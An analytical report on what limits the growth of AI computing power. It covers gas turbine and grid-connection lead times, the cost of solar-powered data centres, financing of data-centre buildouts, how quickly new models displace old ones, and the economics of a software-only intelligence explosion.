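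Regulators also have to decide who pays for new data centre infrastructure. It could cost a typical Virginia household $37 a month, according to a report by the state's legislature that Newkirk and colleagues cite.

Developers of new power plants wait in a different queue from electricity customers. They apply to the regional grid operator, which studies whether the grid can carry the plant's output. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage in these queues in the US at the end of 2023, roughly twice the capacity of all existing US power plants. Most of it will probably never be built, since only about 14% of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023.

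The queue for new loads is harder to measure than the queue for generators, because each utility keeps its own list and developers often apply in several places for one project. The two queues are also linked, since a utility short of generation may be unable to serve a new data centre until some of the power plants in the generator queue open. Reported waits for "interconnection" often combine the two, and nearly all the better-documented figures are for generators.

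### The queue for gas turbines

A developer that wants to generate its own power with gas turbines faces a backlog of orders. GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers along with Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, shipped 5 gigawatts of turbines in the third quarter of 2026 and signed contracts for 11 gigawatts, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). That raised its total under contract to 122 gigawatts, or about six years of output at the third-quarter pace.

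The queue for gas turbines lengthened quickly during 2026. In April, MarketBeat reported that GE Vernova put its lead times at about three years and had about 10 gigawatts left to sell for 2029 and 2030 combined. By October it was selling slots for 2032. Siemens Energy's lead times were three years or more in August (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years, depending on the turbine model.

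The average wait is roughly the backlog divided by yearly output. In August 2026, Jaffe (2026) put the three companies' backlogs at 116, 69 and 35 gigawatts, a total of 220. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* puts world manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, and the research firm BloombergNEF estimates that other manufacturers hold about a third of it. The three companies can therefore make about 40 to 47 gigawatts a year, so their backlog equals about five years of output. The real wait may be shorter, because factories are expanding and some buyers will give up their places. GE Vernova's total includes slot reservations, deposits that hold a future place on the production line.

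Luckow (2026) reports in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* that buyers ordered more than 100 gigawatts of turbines in 2025. Manufacturers can build 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, so a year of such orders adds at least five to eight months to the wait.

A single buyer can shorten its own wait by paying more, such as by buying another customer's slot. AI companies can easily afford this. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie describes a planned 9.2-gigawatt gas project costing $33 billion, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. A data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so generation at that price would add less than 15% to the cost, even allowing for cooling and other overheads. GE Vernova expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders, but that increase would hardly deter an AI company.

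As with ASML's lithography machines, a higher bid only changes who gets the next gas turbine. Total deliveries rise only as turbine factories and their suppliers expand. About 80% of GE Vernova's gas customers are traditional buyers such as utilities, so AI companies have many other buyers to outbid.

Money is less useful for moving up the queue for grid studies, because utilities generally have to process applicants by fixed rules. A rich developer does better to buy a site that already has a connection. xAI did this in Memphis, although the connection was far too small for its needs.

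### Why suppliers expand slowly

Turbine makers have expanded, but demand has grown more. GE Vernova installed over 200 machines in its factories during 2025 and hired nearly 1,000 production workers, according to a company transcript (GE Vernova, 2026). It aimed to be making 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026, and it shipped 5 gigawatts that quarter, which matches that rate. Its next target is 24 gigawatts in 2028, only 20% more. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity, according to *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (Penrod, 2026).

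Electrical Contractor reports that extra shifts would not solve the turbine shortage, because too few craftspeople can make the parts that face the hottest gases. BloombergNEF also says the limits come before final assembly. It expects capacity to make the largest turbines to grow by 59% by 2030, but capacity to make aeroderivatives, smaller turbines based on jet engines, to grow by only 39%, partly because the aerospace and defence industries compete for the same parts. AI companies therefore can't escape the shortage simply by switching to smaller turbines.

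Manufacturers also remember the last boom. *Footnote to History*, an account of the turbine business, reports that yearly sales had peaked at 9 to 10 gigawatts in the mid-1980s but exceeded 60 gigawatts in the bubble that began in 1997–98. It also describes suppliers rationing factory space and demanding non-refundable deposits, much as they do now. The economist Hill finds that investors put more than $240 billion into American gas plants between 2000 and 2006, and links the boom to electricity deregulation and overinvestment. When the boom ended, turbine makers had far more capacity than they could use.

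A new factory pays off only over many years, so a maker that doubles its capacity for a five-year boom may lose money on it. Turbomachinery International (2025) gives this as a reason for caution, along with the difficulty of finding trained workers. Siemens Energy was also cautious because its wind business had expanded too fast, and the resulting breakdowns cost it billions of dollars. An executive told Semafor in March 2025 that "we cannot afford to have another hiccup".

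At that time, technology companies had not offered the long-term supply contracts that would have made expansion safer. Reservations with deposits now shift some of the risk to buyers, and manufacturers have become more confident. Siemens Energy told analysts in November 2026 that high demand could last until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). The company is also expanding its transformer factories, but the planned 50% increase will take until 2030.

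High prices have also attracted smaller suppliers. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*), and BloombergNEF expects South Korea's Doosan Enerbility to more than double its capacity. But manufacturers outside the largest three will supply only about a fifth of the new capacity to 2030.

### Ways round the grid

AI companies have found several ways to get power before a normal grid connection is ready. The fastest has been to rent gas turbines, as xAI did. Newkirk and colleagues expect continued building to use up the supply of rental machines and spare grid capacity. On-site turbines also need a gas supply, and Turbomachinery International warns of secondary bottlenecks in pipelines and compressor stations.

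Old power plants already have buildings and grid connections. In September 2024 the power company Constellation announced that it would reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019, and sell the electricity to Microsoft. It planned to restart the reactor in 2028, then moved the date up to 2027. Three years from announcement to restart would be far less than Vogtle took, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition to reopen.

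A data centre can also agree to use less power at peak hours. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most of their equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption. That is equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. The estimate covers generation only, so a data centre on a crowded local line might still have to wait.

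Batteries make such agreements easier to accept. Norris and colleagues estimate that the average cut would last about two hours, so a four-hour battery could keep the chips running throughout. Batteries can also smooth the sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start or pause together during training. A site without a grid connection still needs solar panels or another power source to charge them.

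### What a faster start is worth

In November 2026, Newkirk and colleagues compared these choices for data centres across the continental United States. They modelled a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two off-grid systems of solar panels and batteries. One solar design distributes alternating current (AC), like the grid. The other distributes direct current (DC), which panels produce and chips use, so it needs less conversion equipment and loses less energy.

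For each of 4,317 locations, the model calculates the hourly power demand of a data centre training AI models, including cooling in the local climate. It then searches for the cheapest version of each off-grid system that can meet the full demand in at least 99% of hours. The main case has 100,000 H100 chips and a peak load of about 131 megawatts.

The usual measure of energy cost divides the lifetime cost of a power system by the energy it delivers, after discounting both. Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the computing that the owner loses while waiting for power:

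speed-adjusted cost = present value of (building costs + running costs + lost computing) ÷ present value of energy delivered

Each idle chip-hour counts as $2.40 of lost computing, the hourly rent of an H100. The discount rate is 7%. In the model, solar with batteries takes two years to build. Gas takes four, because the turbines take three years to arrive and some of the construction has to wait for them. Grid connections take 2.5 to five years, depending on the region.

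Without the value of speed, the grid is generally the cheapest choice. With it, the DC solar system wins in most places.

| Cheapest option after adjusting for speed | Gas plant ready in four years | Gas plant ready in three years |
|---|---|---|
| DC solar with batteries | 85% of locations | 56% |
| Grid connection | 15% | 9% |
| Off-grid gas | Almost none | 35% |

In west Texas, the DC solar system delivers electricity at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. A site drawing 100 megawatts on average would pay about $190 million a year more for solar, or $2.2 billion over 25 years after discounting. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for one year costs $2.1 billion at the study's rental rate. By this rough calculation, solar is worth its higher price if it opens a little over a year before the grid connection would.

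This probably overstates the cost of waiting, because a developer with no power can put off buying the chips. Writing off a $40,000 H100 over six years costs about $0.76 an hour, and subtracting that from the rent leaves $1.64. In the Texas example, solar would then need a head start of about a year and a half. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that in the median location, solar and the grid cost the same when a chip-hour is worth $1.61, so at $1.64 solar would beat the grid in only about half of the locations. However, they also argue that the market rent is a minimum, since training a leading model is probably worth more to its developer than renting out the chips. A company that would fall behind competitors by waiting has good reason to value its chip-hours above the market rent.

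The waiting times are less certain than the costs. Newkirk and colleagues estimate the wait for a grid connection from the queue for new generators, because no comparable data exist for new loads. Their two-year estimate for solar comes from earlier research and industry experts, and some of the protective equipment for large DC systems is not yet on the market. Their three-year estimate for turbines is now optimistic for a buyer at the back of GE Vernova's queue. They also leave out the cost of upgrading the grid for a large customer, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

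Weather and land limit the solar option further. The system has to supply power through the longest cloudy spell, so electricity costs 21 cents at a site in Colorado but 61 cents at one in foggy northern California that gets almost the same yearly sunlight. The study assumes about four acres per megawatt of panels. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, a site drawing 100 megawatts needs at least 1,700 acres, and a gigawatt campus would need ten times as much. Solar is therefore more practical for a site of the modelled size than for the largest campuses.

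A more dependable power supply is worth paying for only up to a point. In the model, raising availability from 90% to 99% of hours saves computing worth about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, but going from 99% to 99.9% costs more than the extra computing is worth in every location. An AI company that accepts a few days of lost computing a year can build a smaller power system, and can also agree to cut its use at peak hours at little cost.

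### The United States and China

China adds power capacity about ten times as fast as the United States. Its National Energy Administration reported growth of about 540 gigawatts in 2025, while the US Energy Information Administration counted about 53 gigawatts of new capacity, including batteries.

Rated capacity exaggerates the difference in useful supply between China's additions and America's. Solar panels made up almost 60% of China's additions, and on average they produce only about a seventh of their rated output there. Growth in electricity use is a fairer measure. China's use rose by about 500 terawatt-hours in 2025, equal to a constant supply of nearly 60 gigawatts. That was about five times the American increase, which was equivalent to 10 to 12 gigawatts.

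Part of China's lead comes from building ahead of demand. Chinese electricity use has grown quickly for decades, so state-owned grid companies plan new lines before customers ask for them, and factories have steady orders for transformers and turbines. American utilities had almost two decades of flat demand, so their planning staff and suppliers shrank. The United States could rebuild some of this capacity, but training workers and building factories would take years.

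A Chinese AI company is therefore less likely to wait for electricity, though American export controls may make it wait longer for advanced chips. Solar panels are also easier to supply than gas turbines. China installed about 315 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025, several times the rated output of all the gas turbines the world can make in a year. Tariffs and trade rules limit American imports of Chinese panels.

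### Fast additions to a slow grid

In the earlier example of a grid that grows by 2% and loses 3% of its equipment each year, half the equipment in use after 14 years was there at the start. A data centre can be powered without replacing the old equipment, because it only needs enough new capacity at one place. A gigawatt is only about 0.2% of average American electricity use. xAI powered its first 100,000 chips within months while almost all of the surrounding grid stayed the same.

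Old equipment can speed up deployment. A 40-year-old power plant with a working grid connection may be the quickest source of supply, and a grid built for summer peaks has spare capacity most of the year for users who can cut their demand at those peaks.

Local solutions become harder as AI's total demand grows. Suppose AI data centres draw 16 gigawatts worldwide and their power use rises 1.8-fold a year. They would need about 13 gigawatts more in the first year, 23 in the second and 41 in the third. The first year's increase equals about a fifth of the gas turbine capacity the world can build in a year, and the third year's equals roughly 60%. By then, AI companies would have far fewer other buyers to outbid, and their growth would depend on how fast the makers of turbines, transformers, solar panels and batteries could expand.

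## How the delays add up along the chain

A company that wants more computing power needs chips, buildings and electricity, and each has its own lead time. These times add up when one step has to wait for another, but when steps run at the same time, such as making chips while builders pour concrete, only the longest counts. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path.

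### A tenfold expansion started in January 2026

OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity and chips equal to about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose a company of that size had decided on 1 January 2026 to increase its computing power tenfold, to the equivalent of 17 million H100s. It would need about 11 gigawatts if chips kept improving at the recent rate until the end of 2027.

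The example uses build times from earlier sections. Adding tools to existing fabs takes 24 months, and making the chips takes another four. Land and permits take an assumed six months. Builders then need 24 months to finish the last roof, roughly the pace at Abilene. Fitting out the halls takes five months once the roof and the chips are ready. New gas power plants take four years. Done one after another, these steps would take more than nine years. The table shows what happens when the company overlaps them, and then when it removes some of the waits.

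| Case | Chips ready | Last roof finished | Power ready | Expansion complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything starts in January 2026 | May 2028 | July 2028 | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| Sites with power due in two years | May 2028 | July 2028 | January 2028 | December 2028 |
| Land and permits also in hand | May 2028 | January 2028 | January 2028 | October 2028 |
| Chips also bought from existing supply in six months | July 2026 | January 2028 | January 2028 | June 2028 |

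Getting power sooner saves only 13 months, because the company then has to wait for the buildings. Already having land and permits removes six months of work but brings completion forward by only two, because the chips then arrive last.

One company can get its chips by outbidding others, but the whole industry can't. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, owners would install about 92 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2027, and this company needs 15 million of them.

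Delays are also more likely when a project depends on several steps. If chips, buildings and power each had an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three would be ready on time would be only 51%. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

OpenAI's own plans are faster than any row in the table. It has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for 2027, which would be a similar expansion in about two years. It can aim for this because much of the work began before 2026, including the Abilene campus in 2024. Its capacity had already grown from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

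### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that lead times get longer as AI companies get bigger, and that this would soon slow the growth of computing power. It estimated the main constraint at each level of investment.

| A lab's investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
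| $3 billion | Building a data centre | One to two years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | Two to three years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | About two years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge fab | Four to five years |

As investment grows from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time rises by four to five years, or roughly one year for each of the four tenfold increases.

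At the time, Epoch AI thought OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI forecast that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would only move the date to about 2032. The delay reaches five years because it accumulates. A simple calculation gives the same result. Suppose each 2.2-fold increase takes a year plus all the extra lead time built up so far. Each increase adds about 0.34 years of lead time, so n increases take roughly

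n + 0.34 × n²/2 years

Reaching a trillion dollars requires 5.3 tenfold increases, which take about ten years instead of five. Epoch AI acknowledged that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months of delay, in which case the same calculation gives a date of about 2032.

Delays accumulate like this only if investors wait for one expansion to pay off before they start the next. Epoch AI thought they would, because the returns are uncertain and the sums are so large. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a project a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI therefore expected investors to expand perhaps tenfold, see what the new capacity earned, and then decide whether to continue. A longer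 lead time delays those earnings and therefore delays the next decision.

However, waiting is also risky. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand they will have. If they buy too much, their margins shrink, but if they buy too little, they lose customers.

The fab rows are the weakest part of the table because TSMC builds fabs for all its customers together. A lab could therefore invest $300 billion without waiting for a new fab, as long as other buyers got fewer chips.

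Epoch AI also limited its claim to a lab's total computing power. It thought labs could keep increasing the compute in their largest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that total.

### Paying before the returns are known

Since 2025, companies and lenders have committed money much earlier than Epoch AI assumed. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mainly leases that had not yet started, according to Fitzgerald. The total was more than five times its planned capital spending for 2026 and nearly eight times as large as a year earlier, the latter according to a machine-written news item from 金融界, *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). OpenAI has also committed itself years ahead, with a single lease for five times the capacity it had at the end of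 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

Anthropic's expansion shows how a company can finance construction before it has the revenue. It announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. The project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion of this before construction began, to pay for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Another $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years.

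Lenders accepted this partly because suppliers took on some of the risk. Broadcom, which sells the TPU systems, backs $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the backed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without backing pays 8.5%. Investors in the unbacked part are also repaid last, so Broadcom's backing accounts for only some of the difference in rates.

The lenders pay out the $34.5 billion in about 16 steps over a little more than a year. But each payment depends on the delivery of more racks, which serve as collateral, not on whether the earlier racks have made a profit. Investing in steps therefore needn't cause the delay that Epoch AI predicted.

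Developers can also get permits and grid connections before they have a customer. Anthropic's data centre supplier, Fluidstack, works with several developers that already had sites with power, so construction can go ahead in several places at once. A government could also pay for capacity that private investors consider too risky. Epoch AI mentioned an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to shorten lead times. Public money would remove the wait for returns, but construction would still take time.

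Investors may also build early because they are too optimistic. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models how a boom could leave lasting capital behind even if share prices later fall. In the model, investment depends on q, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it:

growth rate of capital = ψ log q − δ

ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices. The economy can settle at a low or a high level of capital, with a threshold between them. If it starts at the low level, investors with accurate beliefs never build enough to cross the threshold. Investors who overestimate returns push up q and build more.

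Their optimism fades as results disappoint. If it starts at x₀, it falls to x₀/(1 + h₀t) after t years, where h₀ is the initial speed of learning. With h₀ = 0.5, half the optimism is gone after two years. If the economy has crossed the threshold before the correction, prices fall but the capital remains. By then AI has shifted income towards owners of capital, who save more, and their saving keeps interest rates low enough to sustain the larger capital stock. If the correction comes before the economy crosses the threshold, the economy returns to the low level.

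Caballero's numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out construction delays. Long lead times would make such a boom more fragile, because a crash in its second year could halt a four-year power plant project halfway. Most of the lasting benefit would come from power plants and buildings, since the chips would go out of service much sooner.

### What had happened by late 2026

Computing power at the leading labs has grown faster than the 2.2-fold trend that Epoch AI expected to slow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on compute has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

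2035 looks much too late for the first trillion-dollar cluster. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, while Epoch AI's figure is $38 billion. A trillion dollars would therefore buy 20 to 26 gigawatts. Outside forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI's growth would then have to slow to 20% a year or less for it to take until 2035 to reach 20 to 26 gigawatts. Even at 1.8-fold a year, far below its recent pace, it would get there in 2029, or in 2030 if only servers and networks count towards the trillion.

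Growth in world supply seems to have slowed, from 3.3-fold a year since 2022 to 2.6-fold in the latest year, but lead times may not be the cause. When additions grow at a steady rate, as they roughly have since the surge of 2023, growth in the total stock gradually settles at the same rate. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth in additions has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia chips.

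Capital spending has accelerated. The table uses figures from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which covers the largest cloud companies.

| Year | Capital spending | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (year not complete) | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (analysts' consensus) | $1.1 trillion | About +40% |
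| 2028 (analysts' consensus) | $1.2 trillion | About +10% |

Analysts expect spending to stay near $1.2 trillion until 2030, but forecasts for 2027 have been rising. The research firm TrendForce raised its estimate of spending growth at nine cloud companies from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Some of the extra money pays for higher prices. Stocktwits' *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics* reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a planned $190 billion to more expensive components. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If price rises took the same share of spending at all four, the companies bought only about 60% more equipment.

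The clearest effect of long lead times so far is a shortage of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. By May, the price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that in September the two companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were behind schedule.

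Construction shows some early signs of slowing. According to figures cited by Uptime Institute (2026), developers added 25 gigawatts of new American projects in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter. Capacity under construction in the main North American markets also fell slightly during 2025, from 6.4 to 6 gigawatts, although these markets probably exclude many of the largest AI sites, in places such as Abilene and rural Louisiana. In November 2026, OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its plans for 2027 after candidates who favour restricting data centres won elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

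Epoch AI's predicted slowdown was therefore not visible by late 2026. Its claim that larger projects take longer still looks right, but companies kept growing by ordering earlier. The labs are also only now reaching the hundreds of billions of dollars at which Epoch AI expected the longest delays.

### One, three and five years ahead

Over one year, the limit on the world's supply of computing power is firm. Almost every large data centre that will open by late 2027 is already under construction, and chipmakers can add little beyond their existing plans except by taking capacity from phones and other products. A single lab can still get more computing power by using another company's data centres, as Anthropic does through its deal with xAI for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The deal costs up to $15 billion a year but required no construction.

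Over three years, the limit is much looser for buyers who order early. Data centres and fab tools ordered in late 2026 could be in use by late 2029, although new fabs would only be starting production and most newly ordered gas turbines would still be undelivered. Some very large projects are already under way. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that site in late 2028, three times OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

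Outbidding other users for computing power will become less effective for leading AI companies during this period. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.6-fold, they would have 80% after just over three years. Their growth would then depend almost entirely on total production.

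Over five years, money is likely to be a tighter limit than lead times. Even a new fab started in late 2026 could reach full output by the end of 2031. But AI chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending must double every year for computing power to keep growing 2.6-fold annually. The table starts from $1 trillion, roughly the yearly rate of AI capital spending in 2026, and compares the resulting spending with current world output.

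| Years of continued 2.6-fold growth | Yearly spending needed | Share of current world output |
|---|---|---|
| One | $2 trillion | Just under 2% |
| Three | $8 trillion | Just under 8% |
| Five | $32 trillion | Just under 32% |

The spending for year five is implausible unless AI greatly increases world output. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta were each already spending more than their operations brought in. If spending instead levelled off after 2027, as analysts expect, better chips would still let the stock of computing power grow about 1.8-fold in 2028, 1.6-fold in 2029 and 1.5-fold in 2030.

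## Better models on chips already installed

The strongest reason to doubt that capital turnover limits AI is that software improvements don't have to wait for new fabs, data centres or power plants. If next year's model is much better than this year's, chips already installed can run it as soon as it is ready.

A company can move chips from one model to another within days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted a new model, Astra, to high-security research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the computing used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work the company analysed, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

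### How quickly new models displace old ones

The most detailed sales data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every major AI company. Buyers can switch models by changing one string of text in their code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs the site's weekly sales from 437 archived copies of its pages and uses official data for the last 22 weeks. The records cover 358 model versions from 41 model developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

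They calculated each version's weekly share of the marketplace's revenue. They measured decline from a version's fourth week, because buyers are still adopting it before then. Their main results concern 62 frontier versions, which ranked in the top tenth of available models for capability when they appeared.

| Time since the fourth week | Part of its revenue share that the median frontier version keeps |
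|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 50% |
| 20 weeks | 25% |
| 1 year | 4% |

Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Price cuts explain almost none of the loss. Developers typically stopped serving a version after 16 months, so a chip used for six years could run four or five generations of models.

How quickly newer models replace older ones depends on the task. A frontier version lost half its share of programming use in nine weeks, but took seven months to lose half its share of role-play use. Its share of translation use did not decline, perhaps because older models were already good enough.

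These figures are weaker evidence about deployment than they appear. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version could lose most of its share while its sales held steady. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median earned only 8% less than at the start. Newer models' sales therefore came mostly from new business, some of which probably ran on new chips. But Zhang and colleagues find that versions lost share within individual applications, so existing customers also changed models.

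OpenRouter's customers also switch models more easily than most. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly because they have to retest their systems with each new model. Consumer chatbots may switch faster, since their owners usually change the default model on the day of release.

Prices give some idea of how much more the same hardware can do. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which alone would cut prices by only 23%. Better algorithms probably account for much of the rest, though thinner profit margins may have contributed.

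### How many AI workers installed chips could run

A rough way to count potential AI workers is to compare chips with brains. An H100 can do about a quadrillion calculations a second, which is also a common estimate for the human brain. By that measure, the world's H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 matched about 16 million brains running non-stop.

A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so ten million brains working around the clock would do the work of about 44 million employees. But estimates of the brain's computing rate vary by a factor of about 10,000.

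| Assumed rate of one brain | Brains matched by ten million H100s | Equivalent full-time employees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 petaflops per second | 1 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1 petaflop per second | 10 million | 44 million |
| 100 petaflops per second | 100,000 | 440,000 |

Even an exact figure for the brain would not settle the question, because an AI system may need more or less computing than a brain for the same work. Chips also run below their rated speed when they wait for data from memory.

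Better algorithms raise the number of workers without new chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple formula:

number of copies = A × K / c

Here K is the computing power available to run the copies, c is the amount one copy needs with today's algorithms, and A is the quality of the algorithms, which is 1 today. If A triples, the same chips can run three times as many copies.

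AI research might need only a small part of the world's chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Under the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, a tenth of that capacity could do the work of about 740,000 full-time researchers, compared with a human staff of several thousand. Under the highest estimate, it could do the work of only about 7,400.

### The argument for a software-only takeoff

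If AI systems can one day do everything that human AI researchers do, a lab could run a huge number of them on the chips it already has. They would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more copies or more capable ones, and those would find the next improvements sooner.

This loop speeds up only if research gets more productive faster than new ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu describe the balance with an equation for the rate at which algorithms improve:

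dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(E, L)^λ

E is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour, and F combines them into total research effort. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and a low value means that ideas get harder to find. λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. θ is a constant.

If labour can easily replace experiments and AI does all the research, research effort grows in proportion to A, and progress accelerates when φ + λ > 1. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 30% less time than the one before. If the first took six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months, so some physical limit would have to end the series. With λ still 1 but φ = −1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and the takeoff would steadily slow. Whitfill and Wu consider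 φ + λ > 1 possible but describe the evidence as mixed.

The research organisation Forethought has simulated such a takeoff with computing power held constant. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* concludes that AI progress over one year could easily be more than three times as fast as its recent pace, and might be more than ten times as fast. Forethought does not expect a 30-fold speed-up without a major new approach to AI.

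### The reply that research needs chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas in experiments that run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

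How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and computing power. Economists often use a formula in which σ is constant. With equal weights on the two inputs, research output Y is

Y = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs and output equal 1 today. If the elasticity σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If E stays at 1, output can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Unlimited AI labour would therefore at most double research output if σ is 0.5 and multiply it by 32 if σ is 0.83.

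| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

The ceiling limits the speed of research, so progress continues after the lab reaches it. At 32 times today's speed, a lab would do 32 years' worth of research in a year. But progress then slows if ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of chips stays the same.

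Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy correspond to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87. An elasticity of 0.7, one estimate for American manufacturing, would limit research to five or six times its present speed.

Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI. The figures usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a takeoff could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And a lab could try several ways of improving AI and concentrate on those that need the fewest chips.

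It also objects that researchers need experiments rather than computing power as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world could run fewer experiments close to that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is fairly good evidence against a sceptic's possible reply that progress requires such large experiments.

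The formula is also questionable at such extremes. It treats its two inputs alike, so at an elasticity of 0.5, giving today's researchers unlimited chips would also at most double their output. The ceiling also depends on the starting point. If a single slow researcher had all of today's chips, the formula would again make the absurd prediction that no number of additional researchers could more than double the speed of progress.

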